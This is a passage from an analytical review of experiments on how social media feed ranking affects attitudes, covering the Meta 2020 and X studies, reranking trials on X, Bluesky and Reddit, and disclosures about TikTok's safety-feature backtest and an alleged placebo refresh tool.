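Meta's researchers and outside academics ran the first experiment together. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues published it in *Science* in 2023 as *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* They recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their feeds. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), a notice from the lead author's school, Princeton SPIA. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a random group saw the newest posts first, while the other participants kept the usual ranking.

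The research team's announcement, University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, reports how much time people spent. Those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time a day than the average American user, so they were heavy users. Those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Since 1.37 ÷ 1.73 is 0.79, switching off the ranking cut time by about a fifth. Some of that time went to rivals. Over the whole study, people with chronological feeds spent 2.19 more hours on TikTok, a rise of 36%, and 5.63 more hours on YouTube, a rise of 20%, as Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. (Iyer also says that they spent 73% less time than the control group, which misreads the first figure.)

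The chronological feed also changed what people saw. The changes in the table are relative, so a 68.8% increase in content from untrustworthy sources means that its share of the Facebook feed rose from 2.6% to about 4.4%.

| Type of content | Share of Facebook feed | Change with chronological feed | Share of Instagram feed | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
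| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | no decrease |

Facebook's ranking that autumn therefore increased the share of rude posts and reduced the share of posts from unreliable sources. Critics of engagement ranking would have expected the first result but not the second. The ranking also reduced the share of posts from the political middle, meaning moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. Like-minded sources accounted for 53.7% of posts on the ranked feed and 48.1% on the chronological feed, and the opposing side for 20.7% and 18.7%.

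The researchers had predicted that a chronological feed would make people less polarised, less informed about the campaign and less politically active. But the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, knowledge of the election or self-reported voting.

The study was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation as small as about 0.03 standard deviations. But a feed could add to polarisation for years without producing that much change in three months. Boxell and colleagues estimated in 2022 that affective polarisation in the US had grown by 1.08 standard deviations in about 40 years, or roughly 0.007 every three months. Facebook can't have caused all of that growth, since much of it happened before the company existed. But even if it had, and switching off the ranking had reversed the growth at the same pace, the effect after three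 months would have been about a fifth of the smallest one the study could detect.

Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. The change might have been too brief, people might get political information from many other sources, or the platforms might have been around for too long. The experiment on X is relevant to the last explanation.

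### The emergency measures

Facebook's ranking changed while the experiment ran. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, many meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that these changes altered the control group's feed and that Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

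Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook dropped by about 24% after the election and stayed lower until March 2021. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, an equally long ranked feed had 59. If the emergency measures had removed 24% of the untrustworthy posts from the ranked feed, it would have had about 78 without them, and the gap would shrink from 41% to 22%. This correction is rough and could be too large or too small, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the measures did not cover the whole experiment.

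The public knows little about most of the 63 changes. Dean Jackson, who helped Congress investigate the attack on the US Capitol, describes some of them in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024), based on a leaked memo that he co-wrote. One measure reduced a post's reach in proportion to the software's confidence that it was hate speech or incitement, so a post judged 60% likely to be incitement lost 60% of its reach. Meta dropped this measure in early December and another, aimed at posts with keywords about voter fraud, on 30 November. The control group's feed therefore changed more than once during the three months.

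Guess and colleagues replied that their results compare the chronological feed with Facebook's ranking at the time, that their paper had warned readers about this, and that their overall conclusions stand. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* also reports a disagreement about how open Meta had been. The company said it had been forthcoming, while Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Meta had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. The editor of *Science* decided the paper needed no correction, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

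Meta could reject study designs only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and it had no power to block findings. Wagner still thought the company had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the academics' independence, though he called the studies rigorous.

The criticism mainly weakens the idea that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation. It weakens the finding on attitudes less, because Bagchi and colleagues have no evidence that opinions would have changed without the measures. But the control group's feed contained less misinformation than usual, so the experiment did not measure the effect of switching off Facebook's ordinary ranking.

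### X in 2023

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that did not need X's help, because users could already choose between the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed. The polling company YouGov recruited active American users, of whom 76% had been using For You, the default, and 24% Following. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them $2.50 to stay on it for about seven weeks and then answer a second survey. In that survey, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

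The 4,965 people who finished made up two experiments. In the first, 1,206 people started on the chronological feed and about half switched to the ranked one. In the second, 3,759 people started on the ranked feed and about half switched to the chronological one. Everyone else stayed on the feed they started with. The table shows how the people who switched differed from those who stayed, in percentage points. All the effects of switching the ranking on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are.

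| Outcome | Level among people who stayed on the chronological feed | Effect of switching ranking on | Effect of switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritise issues that Republicans stress (score out of 100) | 37.8 | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Hold a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
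| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The issues in the second row include inflation, immigration and crime. Scores on that measure rise in steps of a third of the scale, so an average increase of 4.7 points is equivalent to about one person in seven moving up one step.

The switch-on comparison included only 1,206 people, so these estimates are imprecise. The true effect on opinions about the Trump investigations could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 points. Gauthier and colleagues also asked many questions, so some answers might have differed by chance. To guard against this, they combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index. The index moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (plausible range 0.04 to 0.21), which is firmer evidence than any single answer. Almost all of the movement came from Republicans and independents,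 but the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off affected partisanship or affective polarisation. A voter could come to think worse of Zelensky without feeling more Republican or liking Democrats less.

A small sample is unlikely to explain why switching the ranking off showed no effect, because that part of the study had three times as many people as the part that switched it on. If leaving the ranked feed had moved opinions back by 0.12 standard deviations, the researchers would almost certainly have detected it.

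### Accounts that stay in the feed

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. A woman's Following feed might contain posts from her friends, a newspaper and a cycling club. If she switches to For You, she sees more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations. She might like an activist's post about crime and follow him. If she later goes back to Following, she will still see his posts, because that feed shows everyone she follows.

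Someone who has used For You for years probably followed such accounts long ago. Switching that person to Following removes posts from accounts they don't follow, but they still see posts from those they followed earlier, which may have shaped their opinions.

The researchers have evidence for most of these steps. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. Activists wrote 27% of posts in For You and 22% in Following, while news organisations wrote 11% in For You and 27% in Following. People who switched to For You became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but not liberal accounts, even though For You also promoted liberal activists. So the result depended on how people responded to the feed as well as on what it showed them.

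The best evidence comes from participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study, which contain no recommended posts from strangers. The share of posts from conservative accounts in these feeds was 9 percentage points higher among people who had spent seven weeks on For You than among people who had stayed on the chronological feed. The two groups had not differed in this way at the start. The For You group had followed new accounts, which changed what they would see with the ranking off.

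The last step is less secure, because nobody in the experiment switched the ranking on and then off again. The researchers infer that follows and opinions last by looking at different people, who were already using For You when the study began. Opinions might also last without the new follows. If a few posts have convinced someone that prosecutors are persecuting Trump, she has no reason to change her mind when the posts stop. New follows probably weren't the only cause of the shift during the seven weeks either, since participants were reading For You the whole time.

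A longer experiment could separate these explanations by moving people to For You for seven weeks, then back to Following, and asking a random half to unfollow every account they had added while on For You. If opinions drifted back only in that half, the new follows would explain why they persisted in the other half.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The Meta and X studies agree where they tested the same thing, though people often present them as contradictory. Both switched off a ranked feed for people who were used to it, and neither found a detectable change in political attitudes or any effect on affective polarisation. Only the X study tested what happens when people first get a ranked feed. By 2020, most people in the Meta study had probably used ranked feeds for years, joining groups and following pages in that time. If ranking had influenced those choices, its effects could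 have persisted in the chronological feed.

Gauthier and colleagues see further support in experiments that paid people to leave Facebook altogether. In 2018, leaving reduced political polarisation, perhaps because people no longer saw the accounts they followed there. But leaving also removes friends' posts, groups and everything else on the platform, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of followed accounts in particular.

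It is still unknown whether switching on Facebook's ranking in 2020 would have changed anyone's opinions, and there are several reasons to doubt that the result from X would carry over. About half of the posts that participants saw on X were political, compared with 13.5% on Facebook. The Meta study took place during a presidential election, when people were hearing about politics from many sources and many had made up their minds. The X study took place in a quieter summer and asked about fairly new events. The surveys also differed, and a measure of polarisation on issues can miss a general move to the right, because Republicans moving right widens the gap between the parties while Democrats moving right narrows it.

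Elon Musk had bought Twitter the autumn before the experiment, which may also have affected the results. Gauthier and colleagues say that effects like theirs depend on what a platform's owner prefers. But *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* found that the ranking already leaned right before Musk arrived, and *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) found a similar lean in February 2023. Musk did not publicly endorse Trump until about a year after the experiment.

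Platform, year and owner cannot explain the asymmetry within the X study, because they were the same for both halves. However, the two groups of users differed. Those who started on the chronological feed had opted out of X's default, were slightly older and better educated than the others, and were more likely to use X for news. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits left the results much the same. A trait that the survey did not measure, such as a wish for control, could still have led people both to choose the chronological feed and to react differently to the ranked one.

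Dropouts are a smaller worry, because the dropout rate was nearly identical for the two feeds. About 22% of the people assigned to a feed never completed the second survey. The share was slightly higher among people who had to change feeds (22.7%) than among those who did not (20.9%). The researchers recalculated their results under extreme assumptions about who had left and concluded that dropouts do not explain them.

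### Effects that spread beyond the user

Like Twitter's holdout experiment, both studies compare individuals on a platform where most other people still have ranked feeds. If ranking leads politicians to write angrier posts, people with chronological feeds will see those posts too, so the comparison won't capture this part of the harm. Milli and colleagues raise this limitation about the Meta study. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that, for this reason, ranking could seriously damage public information even if experiments find little or no effect on individuals.

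Measuring this would take an experiment on whole communities or a platform-wide change. The nearest substitute so far is a simulation. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, modelled how Italian Twitter users came across and retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. When they gave every simulated user a chronological feed, users spread their attention over more accounts, the audiences of different political camps overlapped more, and retweeting fell modestly.

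An experiment on separate individuals would not detect a change in how audiences overlap. But the model takes the posts of politicians and news outlets as given, so it leaves out the effect that Clementson describes. It also reproduced the real divisions between audiences only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.61.

### Influence and disempowerment

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile for conservative opinion. Most people would not notice this in themselves or in a friend. Costa's article for one of the researchers' universities, *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, calls shifts of about this size "small but meaningful". They are large for seven weeks of using an app, though an opinion about an investigation is much easier to change than a vote.

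In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, cites a figure of 21% of American adults who use X, or about 54 million people. The study's 5.5% estimate can't be applied to all of them, because it covers active users who had been on the chronological feed, and most people on X were already using For You. The study doesn't show how far years of use had moved those For You users, or whether the effect keeps growing after seven weeks.

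A change of opinion does not by itself amount to disempowerment, since newspapers and colleagues change people's minds too. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist who commented on the same study, thinks the shift could be a by-product of ranking that promotes whatever gets the most engagement, which in this case was conservative content. Laspra thinks the study does not demonstrate massive manipulation. Even if Quattrociocchi's explanation is right, the company could still be manipulating users by Klenk's definition, because a feed that promotes posts for their engagement may do so regardless of whether they give people good reasons.

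The asymmetry is more troubling for users' control than the size of the shift. Someone who doesn't want a company's ranking to influence her politics can switch to Following and reasonably think she has solved the problem. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, some of the influence remains in the list of accounts she follows. She chose those accounts herself and can still remove any of them, but she would need to know which ones she found through the ranked feed, and X doesn't tell her that when she switches it off.

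Neither research team asked participants whether they endorsed what had happened to them. In a future study, researchers could show people the accounts they had followed since joining the ranked feed, along with their answers from before and after, and ask what they wanted to keep. If most people kept nearly everything, the feed's influence would look like ordinary persuasion. If many unfollowed the activists and said their earlier answers were closer to what they really thought, that would be good evidence that the feed had taken away some of their control over their beliefs.

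## Experiments that change how posts are ranked

Switching off a ranking algorithm changes many things at once, and their effects can cancel out. On Facebook in 2020, for example, the chronological feed had a smaller share of uncivil posts but a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources. If seeing fewer uncivil posts made people less hostile to the other party, and seeing more posts from untrustworthy sources made them more hostile, a survey might show no change. Researchers can learn more by keeping the ranked feed and changing one thing, such as how high hostile posts appear.

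### Rearranging a feed from outside

Researchers used to need a company's help to change how its feed ranked posts. A browser extension that works much like an ad blocker now lets them reorder the feed without that help, according to Beckwith's news release *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*. When someone opens X on a computer, the extension intercepts the posts that X has sent and passes them to the researchers' server. A language model there scores each post, and the extension displays the posts in a new order after a delay of about three seconds. The participant's account and the posts are real. But the extension can mostly rearrange only what the platform has already selected and, like the extensions used in audits, it doesn't work in phone apps.

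On a mock platform, researchers control everything, including which posts exist, but people use it for only a few minutes, without their friends, and because someone asked them to. The social network Bluesky offers a third option because it lets outsiders build feeds for its users. Researchers can design the whole ranking and still study people on a platform they already use.

### Feelings about the other party

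Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the For You feed on X. Their paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, appeared in revised form in *Science* in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw in the first three days, when the extension changed nothing.

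The researchers then ran two seven-day experiments at the same time, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts so far down the feed that the treated group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. The table shows the differences from the control groups, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

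| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, the day after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth toward the other party, while using the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, while using the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while using the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All these differences are statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. The true gain in warmth after the experiment could plausibly be between 0.2 and 4.1 points. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. The changes in anger and sadness did not appear in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably short-lived.

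About three quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X. This makes it less likely that they adjusted their answers to suit the researchers. It also means a change in ranking can affect people's moods without making them feel steered.

The evidence on engagement is mixed. In the 2024 version of the paper, neither experiment significantly changed time on X, the number of visits, or how often people liked and reposted what they saw. But ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that, in the published version, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, though they engaged at a slightly higher rate with the posts they saw. A company that ranks by engagement might therefore lose a little engagement by showing less hostility.

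Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025), says these results appear to contradict Meta's finding that a chronological feed had no effect on polarisation. Both results can be right, because the two experiments removed very different amounts of hostility. The chronological feed cut uncivil posts from 3.2% of the Facebook feed to about 1.8%. On X, the extension cut hostile posts from roughly 10.6% of the feed to 1%, a drop about seven times as large in percentage points. This comparison is rough because the experiments defined hostility differently.

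A larger experiment tested whether such effects survive for months. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed the feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit users from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives:

- moving up posts and comments that show qualities such as curiosity and compassion
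- doing the same while moving down insults and outrage
- replacing political posts with ones likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans
- replacing them with posts that break stereotypes about the parties
- adding news from 95 credible outlets of varied political leanings

On average, the alternative rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Part of this came from people feeling less warm toward their own party, which is less obviously an improvement. Individually, only the ranking that moved insults down and the one that added news had significant effects on polarisation, although the estimates for the other three were in the same direction.

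Engagement changed little. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. But participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly when the extension added news or posts that broke stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these posts may have been unpleasant to read or may have displaced posts that people valued.

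The participants had agreed to an experiment, but a company that adopted such a ranking without telling users would be steering them toward feelings it approved of. They would have no more say than they have over engagement ranking. Ranking feeds by values that users choose would be one way to give them a say.

### What people think others are like

Feeds can also mislead people about one another. Suppose a woman follows 100 accounts. Ninety-five post once a day about ordinary things, and five each post ten insults a day about the other party. Even in a chronological feed, about a third of the posts (50 of 145) are insults, though they come from only five accounts. If the insults draw replies and an engagement-based feed moves them up, they may fill most of her screen. She could reasonably conclude that the people she follows hate the other party.

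William Brady and colleagues tested three feeds on Bluesky with 2,000 Americans over the eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. They randomly gave each person an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed. The last of these reduced the prominence of the extreme and very frequent posters that engagement ranking tends to promote. Despite its name, it did not aim to balance political views.

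The engagement-based feed amplified moral outrage and political content most, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from the university's business school, puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%. People with the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and overestimated that hostility. They were also less accurate at judging how acceptable others found toxic posts.

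Yet they did not differ significantly from people with the other feeds in how they posted, liked or shared. Few participants on any feed engaged with toxic or morally charged posts. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reported earlier experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. It found that engagement ranking made people overestimate how common moral and emotional political posts were, and that this was linked to a stronger intention to post such things themselves. The Bluesky result suggests that intentions stated on a simulated platform may not carry over to behaviour on a real one, at least within two months.

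The diversified feed showed people less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based feed, and improved their judgement of what others found acceptable. Northwestern's description mentions lowering the probability of toxic posts as part of the design, which would make the fall in toxicity less surprising. But Kellogg Insight says the algorithm did not moderate content and only reduced the prominence of the most amplified accounts. If so, a platform could reduce toxicity without judging the content of each post.

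After the election, people with the diversified feed also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. This is evidence against the idea that people want the outrage they get. But Bluesky's users lean left, and many were presumably upset by the election result, so the gain in enjoyment might be smaller on another platform or in a month with less political news.

### Opinions and facts

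Opinions on familiar policies seem much harder to change. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Naijia Liu and colleagues describe three experiments in which people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage on an imitation of YouTube. They then chose up to four more videos, each from a list of four. For some people, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for others only two did. People watched for 23 minutes on average and answered questions about the policy afterwards.

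The researchers scored opinions from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Most comparisons showed no effect of slanted recommendations. The two exceptions came from one of the minimum wage experiments, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right.

These results are weaker evidence about the effects of recommendations than they seem, because the slanted lists hardly changed what people watched. The lists raised the share of chosen videos that matched a person's own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Each person made four choices, so the increase was about a quarter to a half of one video per person, which would change few people's minds about gun control.

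Liu and colleagues' fourth experiment was a stronger test of the rabbit hole theory. In a single sitting, they showed 1,032 people a fixed sequence of minimum wage videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increasingly extreme sequences had no detectable effect on opinions compared with the constant ones. Moderates' opinions did shift modestly depending on whether the videos were liberal or conservative, so a one-sided run of videos may persuade people a little.

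In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026) found larger differences between rankings when they asked people about the same topics as the posts they had just read. They first had 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, upvote, downvote or ignore 72 short posts on six topics, including social media regulation, religion and forecasts about society. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs before and after reading feeds of three posts.

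University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* lists the five ways in which the researchers chose the posts. One was random. The others are easiest to compare with two invented posts that 100 liberals and 100 conservatives have voted on:

| Votes | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals in favour | 70 | 45 |
| Conservatives in favour | 5 | 40 |
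| Votes against | 60 | 10 |

Ranking by total engagement puts post A first, with 135 votes to 95, even though many of those votes are against it. Personalised engagement ranking counts approval from a person's own side, so a liberal sees A first and a conservative sees B. "Bridging-based" ranking promotes posts that both sides approve of, so everyone sees B first. "Intelligence-based" ranking promotes posts likely to move a group's beliefs closer to the truth, which requires different information.

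*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) reports that personalised engagement ranking left people with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other method tested. Bridging-based ranking increased agreement between liberals and conservatives, and intelligence-based ranking improved accuracy, but only on some topics. Neither method was best in every case, and the gains in accuracy came mainly on questions with an objective answer.

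People also rated the posts from personalised engagement ranking as more insightful. A platform that ranked posts by how insightful its users rated them could therefore end up with the feed that misinformed them most. This is a problem for replacing clicks with stated preferences, because people can't report errors they haven't noticed.

Burton and colleagues' participants read only three posts and gave their new beliefs straight afterwards. Stray and colleagues' experiment suggests that knowledge is harder to change in ordinary use. News made up as much as 15% of the feed in the group that received extra news, but this group did no better on questions about current events. Both findings can be true, because Burton and colleagues asked about the topics of posts that participants had just read, while people who scroll past more headlines may not read them, or may already have heard the news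 elsewhere.

### Which outcomes move most easily

People's feelings while scrolling seem to change most readily, followed by their beliefs about what other people are like. Warmth toward the other party shifts by a point or two, and opinions on long-standing issues hardly move. Factual beliefs can shift when a post directly addresses the question, but general knowledge of the news did not change.

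A plausible reason for this order is that anger responds to the last few posts a person has read, while her opinions have other sources. She has little besides her feed to tell her what strangers in her network think, but her view of gun control draws on years of news and conversations. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, switching the ranking on shifted people's opinions about fairly recent events but not their party affiliation, which fits this explanation.

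The order is tentative, because the studies used different scales and the opinions that barely changed had the least time to change. Participants spent 23 minutes on the imitation of YouTube and eight weeks on the Bluesky feeds. Stray and colleagues measured several outcomes in the same people, and one doesn't fit the order. Their rankings changed warmth toward the other party but not people's beliefs about how much support partisan violence has.

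Mistaken ideas about others may matter more than anger for users' control over their beliefs. A user can notice that her feed makes her angry and close the app, but if she thinks everyone she follows despises the other party when only a few do, she has no easy way to find out.

### Brief effects and slow ones

Piccardi and colleagues compare their shift of about two points to three years of rising hostility between American parties. The comparison helps convey the size of the effect but not how long it lasts. The effect must level off or fade, because if every week with fewer hostile posts added another two points, a participant would go from the bottom of the 100-point scale to the top within a year.

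Stray and colleagues' results suggest that the effect levels off, since their rankings had a similar-sized effect after several months. The comparison isn't exact, because Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only on a computer, while Stray and colleagues could not alter what people saw on their phones. This lower exposure to the new rankings might have hidden a growing effect. Stray and colleagues think they measured a stable effect, because users generally take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. But participants took the last survey while the extension was still changing their feeds, so it is unknown whether the effect would last after the feeds returned to normal.

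Studies that question people minutes after a video or post are the most likely to overstate brief changes. They can also miss slow changes almost completely, and so could the Meta experiment. By Stray and colleagues' figures, the gap between how warmly Americans feel towards their own party and towards the other has grown by about 0.6 points a year, or roughly 0.01 points a week. Piccardi and colleagues designed their experiment to detect shifts of about 2 points. In six months the gap would grow by only 0.3 points, which even Stray and colleagues' much larger experiment would probably miss.

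Like the on-off experiments, these studies do not measure any effect of ranking on what politicians and journalists write. Stray and colleagues expect that people would write more constructively if a whole platform rewarded constructive posts, which would add to the benefit. That may happen, but writers could also learn to make partisan attacks sound curious and compassionate enough for the software to promote them.

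## Company tests, court cases and regulators' findings

Platforms experiment with their feeds every day, on a larger scale and with far better data than academics who rearrange feeds from outside. Companies seldom publish these tests, but lawsuits and regulators have forced the release of some records.

These disclosures differ in how thoroughly they have been checked. A state's lawsuit contains allegations that its lawyers still have to prove. A preliminary finding by the European Commission, the EU's executive, is a provisional view that the company can contest before any decision. Jurors reach a verdict after hearing both sides, though a higher court can overturn it.

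Lawyers or journalists have usually chosen which sentences from internal documents the public sees. A complaint by the Commonwealth of Massachusetts quotes TikTok's head of child safety policy calling the algorithm "really good" and then worrying about what it may displace, including "sleep, and eating, and moving around the room". The complaint omits whatever came between the two remarks. The quotation strongly suggests that someone senior had thought about the problem, but it is poor evidence of how many children lose sleep.

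### A safeguard withheld from 15 million people

In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that could harm people who watch them repeatedly. According to a letter that two senators sent to the company, it did not mention that about 10% of its US users, some 15 million people, would not get the change (Office of Senator Blackburn (2026)).

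The public learned of this in August 2026, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported on a 14-page internal review from March 2023. The review is under court seal, so other accounts of it rely on Bloomberg's. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users "by design"* explains that TikTok was running a "backtest", which kept a holdout group on the old version. TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed would retain users less well, and the test ran for up to a year. Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, quotes the reviewers as saying that the company had to strike "a delicate balance" between keeping people safe and measuring the change's effect on the number of daily users.

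On 25 January 2022, TikTok selected Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York, at random for the control group. He died by suicide the following month. The reviewers examined the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. They found that almost 10% broke TikTok's rules, and that another 73% did not but had themes such as sadness or personal struggles. They wrote that the safeguards "did not take effect on this user by design".

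This does not establish that the test, or TikTok, caused his death. Nobody can know what he would have watched or done with the safeguard on, and distress may lead people to look for sad videos. Interpreting the 73% also requires a comparison with similar viewers who had the safeguard. TikTok told Congress in May 2023 that it did not believe using the platform had caused any user's suicide. His parents sued the company that year. A judge dismissed the case in 2025 under Section 230, a 1996 US law that shields online companies from liability for what their users post. The family's appeal was still pending when The Next Web reported on the review.

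Backtests are ordinary practice, and Facebook's two-year test without its clickbait rules worked much the same way. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* explains that TikTok had changed its recommendations and wanted to see how the change performed. A former leader on TikTok's trust and safety team criticised how the company ran the test, telling Bloomberg that the control group was too large and that TikTok should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos. TikTok's own reviewers recommended a control group of under 1% and a limit of seven days. They noted that even 1% would leave at least 1.8 million Americans without the update.

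TikTok said the test was routine and that it had since refined its methods. In a court filing, it confirmed that some users may keep the original version during a test, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for those users (Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026)). That denial is hard to accept if the safeguard worked, because users without it had less protection. It is more reasonable if TikTok did not yet know whether the safeguard worked, but in that case the company had to measure harm as well as use.

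The review is strong evidence that TikTok's staff had identified repetition as a danger, built a safeguard to reduce it, and treated the safeguard's effect on use as important enough to delay its full release. It doesn't show that TikTok always puts engagement first, because 90% of users got the safeguard. The senators also asked whether the company had ever dropped or altered a safety feature after finding that it could affect engagement. A documented case would be stronger evidence of TikTok's priorities than the backtest.

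They also asked for the results, including how much the safeguard had reduced repetitive content. Because TikTok assigned people at random, those results could show how the change affected feeds and use across a very large group. Averages might still miss the people who matter most here. The safeguard could make a great difference to one user in a thousand, equivalent to 15,000 people in the control group, while hardly changing the group's average use.

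### The refresh button

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued TikTok in 2024, accusing it of designing its platform to addict children and misleading people about its safety. On 7 October 2026, a court unsealed further allegations about Algo Refresh, a tool for resetting recommendations. New York alleges that in 2023 thousands of people, including teenagers and children, turned the tool on and received a version that did nothing (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). TikTok then allegedly compared them with people who had the working version to see how the tool affected time spent on the app and ad revenue.

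According to the lawsuit, a product manager for digital wellbeing objected in an internal chat that the feature was "about algorithm transparency and control" and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that". The state also alleges that the working version changed recommendations only temporarily, although TikTok had told users that it would reset them.

TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations in court. It said in a statement that, like most companies, it regularly tests products and features to understand how they work in the real world. The statement does not address the placebo versions. In May 2025, a judge refused to dismiss the state's claims but struck out some other allegations (Mealey's *Justice Denies TikTok Motion To Dismiss In New York Suit* (2025)). That ruling came before the placebo claims and did not decide whether the original claims were true.

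A company can have a scientific reason to use a placebo. People who press a refresh button may feel better, or stay longer, simply because they have done something, and a version that does nothing lets the company separate that effect from the effect of new recommendations. But patients in a drug trial know they may get a dummy pill, whereas TikTok's users, according to the lawsuit, believed they had activated the feature.

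The alleged placebo test is worse than the backtest in one respect, because TikTok would have let people think they had a control that they did not have, whereas in the backtest it withheld a change they had never asked for. A girl who presses the button to get rid of diet videos, and then sees more of them, may conclude that her own habits are to blame. If the allegation is true, the test is a clearer example of hidden influence, in Susser and colleagues' sense, than most ranking is, because she could not easily have discovered it. She would also have been right to feel that the control had failed. Still, tests on a few thousand people can't explain why so many users of other platforms, and of TikTok today, say that such buttons do nothing.

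### The Los Angeles verdict

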